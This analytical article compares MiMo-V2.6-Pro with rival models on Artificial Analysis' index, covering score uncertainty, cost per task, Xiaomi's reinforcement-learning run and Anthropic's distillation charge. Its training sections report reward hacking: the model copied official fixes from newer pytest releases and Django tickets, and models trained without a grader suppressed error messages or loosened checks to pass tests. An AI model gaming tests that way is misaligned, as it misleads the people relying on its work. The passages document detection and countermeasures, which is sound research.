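Grok 4.7, the new model from Elon Musk's SpaceX, came out on the same day as MiMo-V2.6-Pro and also scored 46, two points more than Grok 4.6. 凤凰网 ran a headline saying that Xiaomi had slain Grok 4.7, and its article quoted an AI commentator known as Chubby, who called MiMo "better than Grok 4.7, much cheaper". MiMo did cost far less per task, but the index gives little support to the claim that it is better.

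Dotson reports an unrounded score of 46.32 for MiMo and attributes the figure to Xiaomi. Grok 4.7's published score of 46 could be rounded from anything between 45.5 and 46.5, so MiMo may have been up to 0.8 points ahead of it or up to 0.2 behind.

Models with the same score can still suit different work. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, it pointed out that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 53 with different strengths. Astra solved 59% of the jobs on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable solved 52%, a difference worth 0.7 index points. Astra also did better on AutomationBench-AA. Fable made up the difference on other tests, including AA-Briefcase and SciCode. These results are a reason to prefer Fable for writing business reports and Astra for running servers.

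### Where MiMo's lead could have come from

Many combinations of component results could produce a total of 46, so the total doesn't show which tests put MiMo ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Xiaomi's launch results don't show this either, because they come from different editions of the tests. Dotson lists 89.9 for MiMo on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 89.1 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 solved only 49% of the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, so two models with similar scores on 2.1 could be far apart on 4.0.

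The same problem arises with AutomationBench. Xiaomi's comparison has MiMo at 53.1 and Opus 5 at 50.3. When Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark on held-out tasks, Opus 5 fully completed 28.3% of the workflows. On the partial-credit score that counts toward the index, Grok 4.6 had 66.7% and GLM-5.3 had 62.2%. MiMo's 53.1 can't be compared with either the full-completion rate or the partial-credit scores.

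The weights rule out some explanations. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the index, so even a perfect result there would have put MiMo only 1.9 points ahead of GLM-5.3. AA-Briefcase alone probably doesn't explain the 2.3-point lead over Kimi K3, because that would take a lead of about 310 Elo points on the test. In July, on the test's first version, Kimi K3 was only 36 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, so MiMo would have had to beat Fable 5 by a wide margin on business projects while finishing well below it overall.

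Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a more plausible source of MiMo's lead over Kimi K3, which solved only 13% of its tasks. If the two models had scored the same on every other test, MiMo would have needed about 36% on this one to lead by 2.3 points. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had already scored 42%. The most likely place for a gain over GLM-5.3 is GDP.pdf, where GLM-5.3 scored 11% and Kimi K3, which accepts images as MiMo does, scored 22%.

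Neither of the old leaders was strong on both tests. A model that matched GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Kimi K3 on every other test would have scored about 47. MiMo may have taken first place in a similar way, by avoiding one very weak result and without setting a record on any test. This explanation also fits Xiaomi's training, in which 68% of the tasks were coding. But it is a guess, and a large gain on CritPt or on factual knowledge would explain the total equally well.

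### How much a gap of one or two points can bear

Published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a 44 can mean anything from 43.5 to 44.5. At 46.32, MiMo led its open-weight rivals GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both published at 44, by between 1.8 and 2.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a published 47, was between 0.2 and 1.2 points ahead of MiMo.

A larger source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. Suppose that the 66 jobs in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are a random sample from a big pool of similar jobs, and that a model can solve 45% of the pool. (The 45% is only an example.) Its result on the sample will usually be a little above or below 45%, depending on which jobs are in it. The typical size of this deviation is the standard error:

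√(0.45 × 0.55 / 66) ≈ 0.061

That is 6.1 percentage points, or 0.6 points on the index. About one sample in twenty would deviate by more than twice as much.

Each model attempts every job three times, which may reduce the standard error. If every attempt at every job had an independent 45% chance of success, the 198 attempts would bring the standard error down to 3.5 percentage points. If the model always solved some jobs and never solved the others, the repeats would add no information and the error would stay at 6.1 points. Real models are somewhere between these two cases.

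The table applies the same reasoning to seven parts of the index, using the largest possible standard error for each number of tasks *n*. For results between 0 and 1, that maximum is 1/(2√*n*), even on tests that give partial credit.

| Component | Tasks | Weight | Largest standard error (percentage points) | Effect on the index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 6.2 | 0.62 |
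| CritPt | 70 | 10% | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 10% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 100 | 5% | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 6,000 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 |

Errors on separate tests partly cancel out. Adding the squares of the figures in the last column and taking the square root gives a combined error of about 1.0 index points, nearly all of it from the four tests with 100 tasks or fewer. The real figure for these seven parts is probably lower, because the column shows the maximum error, which occurs at a success rate of 50%. For example, GLM-5.3 scored 11% on GDP.pdf, which gives an error of 0.3 index points instead of 0.5.

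However, the table leaves out 40% of the index, including both tests with Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis shows 95% confidence intervals for the AA-Briefcase ratings. A hypothetical interval of ±40 Elo points would add an uncertainty of ±0.3 index points. A standard error of about one point for the whole index is therefore a reasonable working assumption.

For two models that took entirely separate tests, the standard error of the gap between them would be √2 times as large, or about 1.4 points. But MiMo and its rivals took the same tests. If the 66 jobs happen to be easier than the pool they stand for, every model benefits, and the gap between two models changes less than either score. With a standard error of *σ* for each model and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the standard error of the gap is

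*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*))

If *σ* is 1 point and *ρ* is 0.5, this comes to 1.0 point.

The correlation matters on Terminal-Bench because only the jobs that one model solves and the other doesn't can create a gap. Two models that each solved 45% of the 66 jobs, and whose successes were unrelated, would disagree on about 33. The standard error of the gap would then be √33 / 66, or 8.7 percentage points. If they failed mostly the same jobs and disagreed on only 16, the standard error would be 6.1 points.

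On these assumptions, MiMo's lead over GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was about two or three standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that it would also lead on a fresh set of similar tasks. The evidence would be weaker if the models' errors were less correlated. A one-point gap, such as that between MiMo and GPT-5.6 Sol, could easily be due to chance.

Hill-Smith gave a margin of one point either way for version 3, which seems to cover only how much the score would change if the company repeated the same tests. If that margin still held for each model, the margin for the gap between two models would be about 1.4 points. MiMo leads its open-weight rivals by more than that, so it probably did do better on these particular tasks.

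As of 22 September, Artificial Analysis had marked CritPt, one component of the index, as "Under review". Each of CritPt's 70 problems is worth about 0.14 index points. Corrections would have had to shift the difference between MiMo and either GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 by 13 to 20 problems to cancel MiMo's lead. A shift of one to eight problems would have been enough to bring MiMo level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

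## What it cost each model to reach its score

MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Grok 4.7 both scored 46, but 凤凰网 put MiMo's cost at $0.13 per index task and Grok's at $3.74, about 29 times as much. Token prices account for only part of the gap. Xiaomi charges $0.435 per million tokens of input (text the model reads) and $0.87 per million tokens of output (text it writes). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists prices of $2 and $6, roughly five to seven times as high. The rest comes from how many tokens each model used and how much of its input was discounted.

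### From token prices to cost per task

For each test, Artificial Analysis adds up what the model's tokens cost. The bill covers new input, cached input (text the host has already processed for an earlier request) and output, both reasoning and answer. Some hosts also charge for storing text in the cache. Artificial Analysis divides the bill by the number of tasks in the test, then averages the results for the ten tests, using the same weights as the index score. If a task in AA-Briefcase costs $1 on average, that test adds 15 cents to the weighted average.

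Companies split text into tokens differently, so a model with a low price per token may need more tokens for the same text. Cost per task accounts for this because Artificial Analysis uses the token counts that each host reports. The price is either the developer's own or the median of all hosts. For the cached share of the input, Artificial Analysis uses its latest measurements of the model's typical cache use, not the share during the test run, so a model's cost per task can change without a new run.

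When Artificial Analysis introduced its cost-per-task measure in June, it divided the total cost by the total number of tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task by that method and on easier tests, so it wasn't necessarily cheaper to use than MiMo.

### Why agents need cheap rereading

An agent sends the model the whole history of its work at every step. Suppose that each step adds 3,000 tokens to the history. The first step then reads 3,000 tokens and the fiftieth reads 150,000. Over all fifty steps the model reads

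3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 3,825,000 tokens

although only 150,000 of them are new. At Xiaomi's input price, this would cost $1.66 without a discount. With 75% off the repeated text it would cost 46 cents, and with Xiaomi's discount of 99% it would cost 8 cents.

The sum in the formula grows with the square of the number of steps, so twice as many steps means about four times as much reading. Results on AA-Briefcase from August fit this well. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task and read 0.5 billion tokens, while Claude Opus 5 took about 103 turns and read 2 billion. (The token counts must be totals for all 91 tasks, since Grok 4.6 can take in only 500,000 tokens per turn.)

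Grok 4.6's price for cached input was $0.50 per million tokens, 75% less than the normal price. MiMo's is less than half a cent. If Grok 4.7 kept its predecessor's price, its cached input cost about 115 times as much per token as MiMo's, which probably accounts for a large part of the 29-fold gap in cost per task.

### MiMo's bill

MiMo wrote 140 million output tokens over the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. That is the median for large open-weight models. At $0.87 per million, the output alone cost

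140 × $0.87 ≈ $122

The nine tests other than SciCode contain 9,462 tasks, so the output cost at most 1.3 cents per task on average. The official figure of $0.13 is ten times as high, partly because it includes input and partly because it is a weighted average across tests. AA-Omniscience supplies 6,000 of the tasks, nearly all of them cheap, but has only 15% of the weight. AA-Briefcase has the same weight with 91 long, expensive tasks. Even if every other test had been free, MiMo's average cost per AA-Briefcase task could not have exceeded about 90 cents.

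MiMo's input bill is harder to work out. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* shows that Grok 4.6 read 4.55 billion tokens and wrote 79.9 million on a later version of the index, 5.0.2, or 57 read for each one written. At the same ratio, MiMo would have read about 8 billion tokens, which would have cost $3,470 at the full price but only about $170 if the cache had covered 96% of them, as in the fifty-step example. The real bill may have been lower, because version 4.3.2 has more short questions than version 5.0.2.

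MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs two to three times as much per task as MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The older model cost $0.05 per task on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Xiaomi kept the same token prices, so 凤凰网's summary of the new model as twice the intelligence for the same money is true only per token. The cost per task presumably rose because the new model uses more input and output tokens.

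### Models with similar scores

The table combines costs from Artificial Analysis and 凤凰网 with rival models' token prices from SpaceXAI and Franzen (2026), *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*. A dash means that none of these sources gives a price.

| Model | Score | Version | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | 4.3 | $10 / $50 | $7.63 |
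| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | 4.3 | – | $3.26 |
| Grok 4.7 | 46 | 4.3.2 | $2 / $6 | $3.74 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 4.3.2 | $0.435 / $0.87 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 42 | 4.3 | $2 / $12 | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 4.3 | – | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 38 | 4.3 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 | 4.3 | $0.435 / $0.87 | $0.05 |

Grok 4.7 cost more per task than GPT-6 Astra, which scored seven points higher, although SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as half the price of comparable models. The claim is true per token against GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4 and $20. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) explains that the model writes far more than Grok 4.6 did, which roughly doubles its cost per task at the same token prices.

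Xiaomi says that its models cost between a twentieth and a sixtieth as much as foreign models of equal intelligence, according to IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026). The comparison with Grok 4.7 falls within that range. MiMo cost about a sixtieth as much as Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable scored seven points higher, so the two aren't equal in intelligence. Some cheaper American models fall outside the range. GPT-5.6 Terra cost 11 times as much as MiMo, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 1.4 times as much, though both scored lower than MiMo.

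The cost per task includes failed attempts, so it isn't the cost of a completed task. For many buyers, the model is also a small part of the total expense. If an employee who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result, the check costs $5, more than the difference in cost per task between MiMo and Grok 4.7. That difference matters most for high-volume work where nobody checks each result.

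### The cost frontier

A model is on the cost frontier, often called the Pareto frontier, if no other model both costs less per task and scores higher. On a chart of score against cost, these models lie along the edge. Anyone who cares only about score and cost would pick one of them.

On 7 September, OpenAI had most of the places on the frontier, including all five reasoning settings of GPT-6 Astra. The others were MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash and the two highest settings of Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's top setting and Astra both scored 53, though Fable cost $4.37 more per task, more than twice as much as Astra. Astra's unrounded score was 52.8, so Fable probably kept its place by a fraction of a point.

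MiMo-V2.6-Pro joined the frontier two weeks later and displaced GLM-5.3-Flash, which cost nearly twice as much and scored four points less. MiMo-V2.5-Pro remained on the frontier because it was still cheaper than its successor, and a company with easy tasks might reasonably prefer it.

The announcement of version 4.3 doesn't include costs for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but the old frontier implies that each cost at least $0.25 per task. Both scored 44, so if either had cost less than that, it would have beaten GLM-5.3-Flash on both score and cost and replaced it on the frontier. MiMo therefore cost at most about half as much as either of its open-weight rivals.

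The real gap was probably wider. Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 had used as many tokens as MiMo and received an equally large cache discount, it would have cost between $0.42 and $0.66 per task. Kimi K3 cost $0.84 on version 4.1.1 in August, the same as Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 cost roughly twice as much as Grok 4.6, so Grok 4.6 must have cost about $1.90 on the September tests. If the harder tests raised Kimi K3's cost in the same proportion, it also cost about $1.90, nearly fifteen times as much as MiMo. Both estimates are rough.

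### Xiaomi's price and everyone else's

Xiaomi sets its own prices, which may be above or below what it costs to run the model. A company that wants developers to adopt its models has a reason to sell cheaply, even at a loss. Xiaomi charged $1 and $3 per million tokens for MiMo-V2-Pro in March (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 7 June, the price of MiMo-V2.5-Pro was down to $0.435 and $0.87 (Public LLM API Prices, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, 2026). American companies cut prices too. The output price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $6 in mid-July (PitchBook, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price*, 2026) to $1.20 by September. These cuts may reflect cheaper computing, fiercer competition or both.

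Because the weights are free to download, other companies can host the model, and their prices help show whether Xiaomi is charging less than it costs to run. They have had longer to offer MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which is the same size and should cost about the same per token. Doubleword's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* lists almost exactly Xiaomi's prices, including the 99% discount on cached input, and Doubleword charges half as much if customers can wait a day for their results. Artificial Analysis compared three more hosts using a blended price, which assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. GMI charged $0.14 per million tokens, DeepInfra $0.25 and Zyphra $0.51. Xiaomi's prices work out at $0.18 on the same basis. Xiaomi's price is unlikely to be far below cost if several independent companies can roughly match it, though they could all be losing money to win customers.

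Franzen points out that some companies have restrictions on using servers in China. They would have to use another host or run the model themselves. Running it themselves means paying for hardware that can hold a trillion parameters, whether or not it is busy. If such a server cost $30 an hour (a made-up figure), it would have to generate 34 million tokens an hour, or about 9,600 per second, to match Xiaomi's output price, ignoring input. At 51 tokens per second for each request, that is nearly 190 requests at once, around the clock. Few companies have that much work for one model, so most that run it themselves would do so for privacy or control, not to save money.

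### 51 or 134 tokens per second?

Franzen, citing Artificial Analysis, reports a speed of about 134 tokens per second for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but the company's own product page listed 51 a day later. A 20,000-token answer, including reasoning, takes about two and a half minutes at 134 tokens per second and six and a half minutes at 51.

The most likely reason is that Franzen's article came out on the evening of the launch, when Artificial Analysis could have made only a few measurements and Xiaomi's servers may not yet have been busy. A different definition of speed could also produce such a gap. Artificial Analysis' methodology measures speed from the first token, but some of its later charts include the wait before it. For a 1,000-token answer, a 12-second wait would reduce 134 tokens per second to 51.

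The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use. MiMo-V2.5-Pro ran at 46 tokens per second, and at 47 on DeepInfra and 53 on Zyphra. But speed can vary widely between hosts running the same weights. For the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) measured 29 tokens per second at Xiaomi in December, 123 at DeepInfra and 563 at Featherless, which was also cheaper than Xiaomi.

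According to Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi*, Pro took 36 minutes per task on version 5.0.2, and Grok 4.6 took 13. Customers who need Pro to be faster can buy UltraSpeed, which costs three times as much. With the same token use and cache discount, UltraSpeed would cost about $0.39 per task, a tenth of Grok 4.7's cost.

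## How Xiaomi trained the model, and Anthropic's distillation charge

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 20 points more than MiMo-V2.5-Pro although it is no larger, a gain Xiaomi credits to reinforcement learning. Luo Fuli, who leads the company's MiMo team, argued this in an essay on X, "The Hard Road to Scaling Up RL". According to 凤凰网, she wrote that a few dozen people had put all their computing power into finding out how far reinforcement learning could go. She thought it was probably the largest single run in the open-source world, and harder than R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in 2025. Eleven days before the release, Anthropic had accused Xiaomi of training on Claude's outputs.

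Much of the gain came from agentic work. Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), compares the two models on several tests, three of which are also in the index. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 1.5% to 34.9%, which added 3.3 points to the index. The score on GDPval-AA rose from 1107 to 1673 Elo, which added 2.8 points. The score on the public edition of AutomationBench rose from 16.0% to 53.1%, and an equal rise on the held-out edition would add 1.9 points. Together, these three gains would account for about 8 of the 20 points, although the tests carry a quarter of the index's weight. AA-Briefcase involves similar work to GDPval-AA, and the same Elo gain there would have added another 4.2 points.

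### Before the reinforcement learning

凤凰网 reported that the base model was unchanged, which seems only partly right. The technical report lists 27 trillion tokens of text, followed by 3 trillion that include images, video and audio. Xiaomi's page on MiMo-V2.5-Pro gives 27 trillion tokens in all, so the company probably reused the text stage and added the second one.

Next, in mid-training, Xiaomi trained the model on many records of agents at work, along with whole code repositories and other material. Xiaomi then gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate worked examples, before starting the reinforcement learning.

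These earlier stages made a large difference on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering jobs. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0, while the new model scored 58.4 at the start of reinforcement learning and 72.6 at the end. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came before the reinforcement learning run that Xiaomi advertised. However, this is only one coding test, and Xiaomi may not have tested both generations under identical conditions.

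### What happens in one step

The run had 30 steps. In each step, Xiaomi had the model attempt 1,568 prompts 16 times each, for a total of 25,088 attempts, or rollouts. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and instruction-following in long contexts 3%. A coding rollout might start with a bug report and a copy of the program, and end when the model submits its patch. The average rollout had between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, about as many as a novel.

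The sixteen attempts at a prompt form a group, because the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, judges each attempt against the others. If *R* is an attempt's reward and *R̄* the average reward in its group, then the attempt's advantage is

*A* = *R* − *R̄*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The training software then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi discards these groups and generates others, so the model made more attempts than it learned from.

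Average task durations varied 66-fold across the 25 sources of training data, so waiting for the slowest attempt would have left most of the chips idle. Xiaomi instead generated attempts, graded them and trained the model at the same time. Whenever a batch was full, it paused the unfinished attempts and resumed them after updating the model, so one long attempt could contain text from several versions of it.

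To correct for this, Xiaomi compared each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that generated it. The ratio of the two determined how much the token counted in training. Xiaomi initially ignored tokens whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 5, and adjusted these limits during training.

Xiaomi showed the progress of both runs on a public web page, as TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reported on 18 September. A day earlier, 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) had reported that Pro was at step 12, with about 301,000 samples and a cost of $806,349. That sample count matches 12 steps of 25,088 rollouts each, or 301,056. The total of about 750,000 rollouts that Xiaomi later announced was therefore for each model, not for Pro and Flash together.

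The first twelve steps cost about $67,000 each. The final total was $2.62 million, so the other eighteen must have averaged about $101,000. The later steps may have cost more because their rollouts were longer. According to the page, rollouts in the first twelve steps averaged only about 83,000 tokens.

### Grading beyond pass and fail

For coding tasks, Xiaomi used test programs to check whether a patch worked. These tests don't measure how clean the patch is, so Xiaomi also had AI agents grade the attempts in one of two ways.

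On some of the easier tasks, an agent first studied earlier attempts and wrote a list of criteria for that task. During training, a grader used the list to score the solution and the way the model had worked. The reward was the product

*R* = *R*(test) × *S*(solution) × *S*(behaviour)

A patch that failed the tests still earned nothing, while one that passed with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earned 0.72. The model could then learn even from a group in which every attempt passed, because the rewards differed.

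On the remaining coding tasks, the grader examined all sixteen attempts together and ranked the passing ones. It considered whether the approach was suitable, whether the patch was precise and no bigger than necessary, whether it had side effects, and whether it fitted the style of the surrounding code. Xiaomi then moved some of the advantage from the worse passing solutions to the better ones. In the example above, the four passing attempts share a total advantage of 3. If two of them are good and two get half credit, the good ones end up with +1.0 each and the others with +0.5. The total is still 3, and the failing attempts keep their −0.25. (Xiaomi also limits how far it scales up any advantage.)

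Xiaomi preserved the total so that the penalties for failure would not outweigh the rewards for success, as they would have if it had only cut the rewards for weaker solutions. Xiaomi says this imbalance can make the model's choice of words increasingly random.

The other kinds of task needed different graders. For office work, programs checked facts such as a value in a database, and an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 judged the rest against a list of yes-or-no criteria. For cybersecurity, the model had to write an input that triggered a known bug. AI judges had given different verdicts on the same input, so a simple program checked whether the crash was of the right type and in the right function.

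Xiaomi tested the comparative grading in a smaller experiment that used Flash, only coding tasks and batches of 128. Without the grading, the model took more turns and wrote more text as training went on, until many attempts hit the length limit and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. With it, the pass rate was still rising at step 52 and the number of turns stayed roughly level. Audits also found that models trained without the grader more often suppressed error messages or loosened checks to get past the tests. This is good evidence that the grader helps, though the experiment used a smaller model and a narrower mix of tasks than the main run.

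### Why Xiaomi froze the router

A small component called the router picks the experts for each token, and the experts are spread over many chips. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them run slowly or run out of memory while the other chips sit idle.

When Xiaomi let reinforcement learning change the router, the load across experts became more uneven. In the layer it monitored, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average after 20 steps. The share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%, or about 84 of the 384.

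Xiaomi then put the original router back into the model from step 20, changing nothing else. The load became balanced again and the benchmark scores didn't change, so the experts were undamaged and the router's drift had brought no benefit. Xiaomi froze the router for the main run, in which the busiest expert stayed at about 5.5 times the average load. Even with the router frozen, one group of chips received over 30 times the average load in some small batches, and training crashed until Xiaomi made room for such peaks.

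### Copying the answer from the internet

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Many of Xiaomi's coding tasks come from real bugs in public software, so the official fix is often online. When asked to fix an old version of the testing tool pytest, the model installed a newer release and read the solution there. For a bug in the web framework Django, it looked up the original ticket and its change history. Both patches might pass every test, but the model would have practised looking up answers instead of fixing bugs.

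Xiaomi began its countermeasures in mid-training, with examples in which the model notices such a mistake in its reasoning and returns to the task. It then removed leftover files that could contain the solution, deleted the later history of each project, and cut off internet access. Next, Xiaomi used a separate "hack agent" to look for ways to cheat. The agent found many that the engineers had missed, and they repeated the cleaning and the search until it found no more.

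During the run, any attempt the grader confirmed as cheating got a reward of zero. In the example with four passing attempts, a cheater's advantage would fall from +0.75 to about −0.19. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout, which could still mean up to 15,000 over the whole run, not counting any undetected cheating.

### What the run achieved, and what $2.62 million leaves out

Pro gained 14.2 points on DeepSWE during the run. Flash gained 17.0, from 48.7 to 65.7, at about a third of the cost. Both also improved on AutomationBench and on Xiaomi's own test of visual coding, though not steadily. They generally used more tokens as they improved, so part of the progress may have come from working longer on each task.

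The skills also carried over to harnesses not used in training. A harness is the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its memory. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained with four simple harnesses and tested with three others, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average DeepSWE score on those three rose from about 50% to 66%. This matters for the index because Artificial Analysis chooses the harnesses in which it runs its agents.

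Luo said the team had scaled up computing power, the variety of tasks, and grading. The grading experiment isolates the effect of grading, but Xiaomi published no comparable test of the large batches or the mix of tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much each of those contributed.

Rollouts cost about $1.15 million, or 43.8% of the $2.62 million total. Training cost $1.14 million (43.5%) and grading $330,000 (12.7%). Each rollout that counted toward training cost about $3.50. The run took less than six days, and 凤凰网 reports that it used 4,000 chips.

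The largest cost missing from this sum is probably pre-training. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per active parameter and token:

6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

If we assume that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the bill comes to about $10 million, four times the cost of the reinforcement learning. The $2.62 million also excludes mid-training, salaries, building thousands of practice environments, and trial runs such as the one in which the router failed.

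It doesn't cover the last stage of training either. After the main run, Xiaomi distilled the skills of several specialised "teacher" models into the final one. The final model wrote its own answers, and a teacher scored them token by token. Xiaomi used this for work that is hard to grade automatically, such as long game-development projects and scientific research. Some of the teachers had learned from "high-quality synthetic demonstrations", but the technical report does not name the model that wrote them. The released Pro scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, slightly less than at the end of the reinforcement learning, so this stage seems to have broadened the model's abilities without improving its coding.

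### Tasks and code for other researchers

Along with the weights, Xiaomi released its training software, its simple harnesses, the log of the run and about 7,000 practice tasks with automatic graders:

| Kind of task | Number | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3,000 | Test programs |
| Web development | 2,000 | Visual grading |
| Reproducing security bugs | 1,000 | Fixed rules |
| Office and knowledge work | 1,000 | List of criteria |

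The training resources also include about 1,000 music-composition tasks. According to 凤凰网, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the public log one of the coolest resources on large-scale reinforcement learning so far.

To give others a small model to start from, Xiaomi also released MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. It is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, trained further on text that MiMo generated. When Xiaomi then trained it on the released tasks, its scores rose on all eleven tests in the comparison, including from 37.1% to 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

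Other labs can therefore check the method on a small model. Repeating the main run would be much harder, even for a lab with a few million dollars to spend. The run's 30 steps could take up to 47,040 prompts, nearly seven times the number of tasks released, although Xiaomi may have used some prompts more than once.

### Anthropic's charge

The Decoder covered the release on 22 September under a headline ending "Anthropic says Claude helped get it there", which ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic's statement is narrower. It dates from 10 September, before the release, and its section on Xiaomi names only one model, MiMo-V2-Pro from March.

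Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Xiaomi saved users' conversations and coding sessions with MiMo, then replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 exchanges through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April. The traffic came through proxy services, which resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

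Anthropic says that, besides copying Claude's answers, Xiaomi had Claude rebuild users' programming environments from the transcripts, tidy up long conversations, invent both sides of exchanges between a developer and a model, and judge the quality of answers. According to Anthropic, the data was meant for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the transcripts contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users.

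Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free to collect such conversations, because most of the traffic began as the free trial was ending. The timing is weak evidence of that motive, since companies often use free trials to win customers.

The content of the traffic is stronger evidence, but someone other than Xiaomi could have had copies of some of the conversations. Many had passed through third-party services that route requests to different models, and Anthropic itself describes a trade in saved transcripts. Anthropic attributes the campaign to Xiaomi with "high confidence" but has not published account records or logs that would let outsiders check. It also competes with the companies it accuses. But it can see traffic that nobody else can, and it gives specific dates, volumes and methods.

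Xiaomi does not appear to have replied publicly. Its technical report mentions Claude as a rival in benchmark tables and Claude Code as a test harness, but doesn't address the charge. China's commerce ministry has rejected similar accusations from American officials as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* reported an earlier statement in which the ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models and accused Washington of double standards. Neither statement addresses the specific allegations against Xiaomi.

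Distillation is an ordinary technique, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), its first disclosure of this kind, in February. Labs routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to covert distillation of its models through fraudulent accounts. In February it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September statement added Xiaomi and others, and gave these volumes for five companies:

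| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Moonshot and Z.ai made the two open-weight models that MiMo overtook. If Anthropic's figures are right, both took far more from Claude than Xiaomi did. Distillation may have helped all three companies catch up with American models, but it is a poor explanation for Xiaomi's lead over the other two.

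### What distillation could do to the score

A lab can use Claude's answers to teach its own model to work more like Claude. This can raise the model's score on tasks neither model has seen, even though questioning Claude can't reveal the answer key of a held-out test. The gain is real in the sense that the model can now do the work. The source of the skill matters for the legal dispute and for judging how well Xiaomi could do on its own, but not for a customer who only needs the work done.

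Distillation from MiMo helped Xiaomi's small model most on the tests where it had been weakest. Before any reinforcement learning, the small model's score rose from 5.0% to 30.3% on AutomationBench and from 32.0% to 44.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. On the older SWE-bench Verified, it rose by only 1.1 points, to 61.1%.

That experiment used much more data than Xiaomi is accused of taking from Claude. The small model learned to reproduce 27.2 billion tokens. If each of the 400,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's output (an assumption), the total would be 0.8 billion tokens, or 3% of that amount. A small amount of good data can still matter. Anthropic says its own research found a significant gain from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A programming environment that Claude rebuilt could also help more than its length in tokens suggests, since a model can practise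 in it many times.

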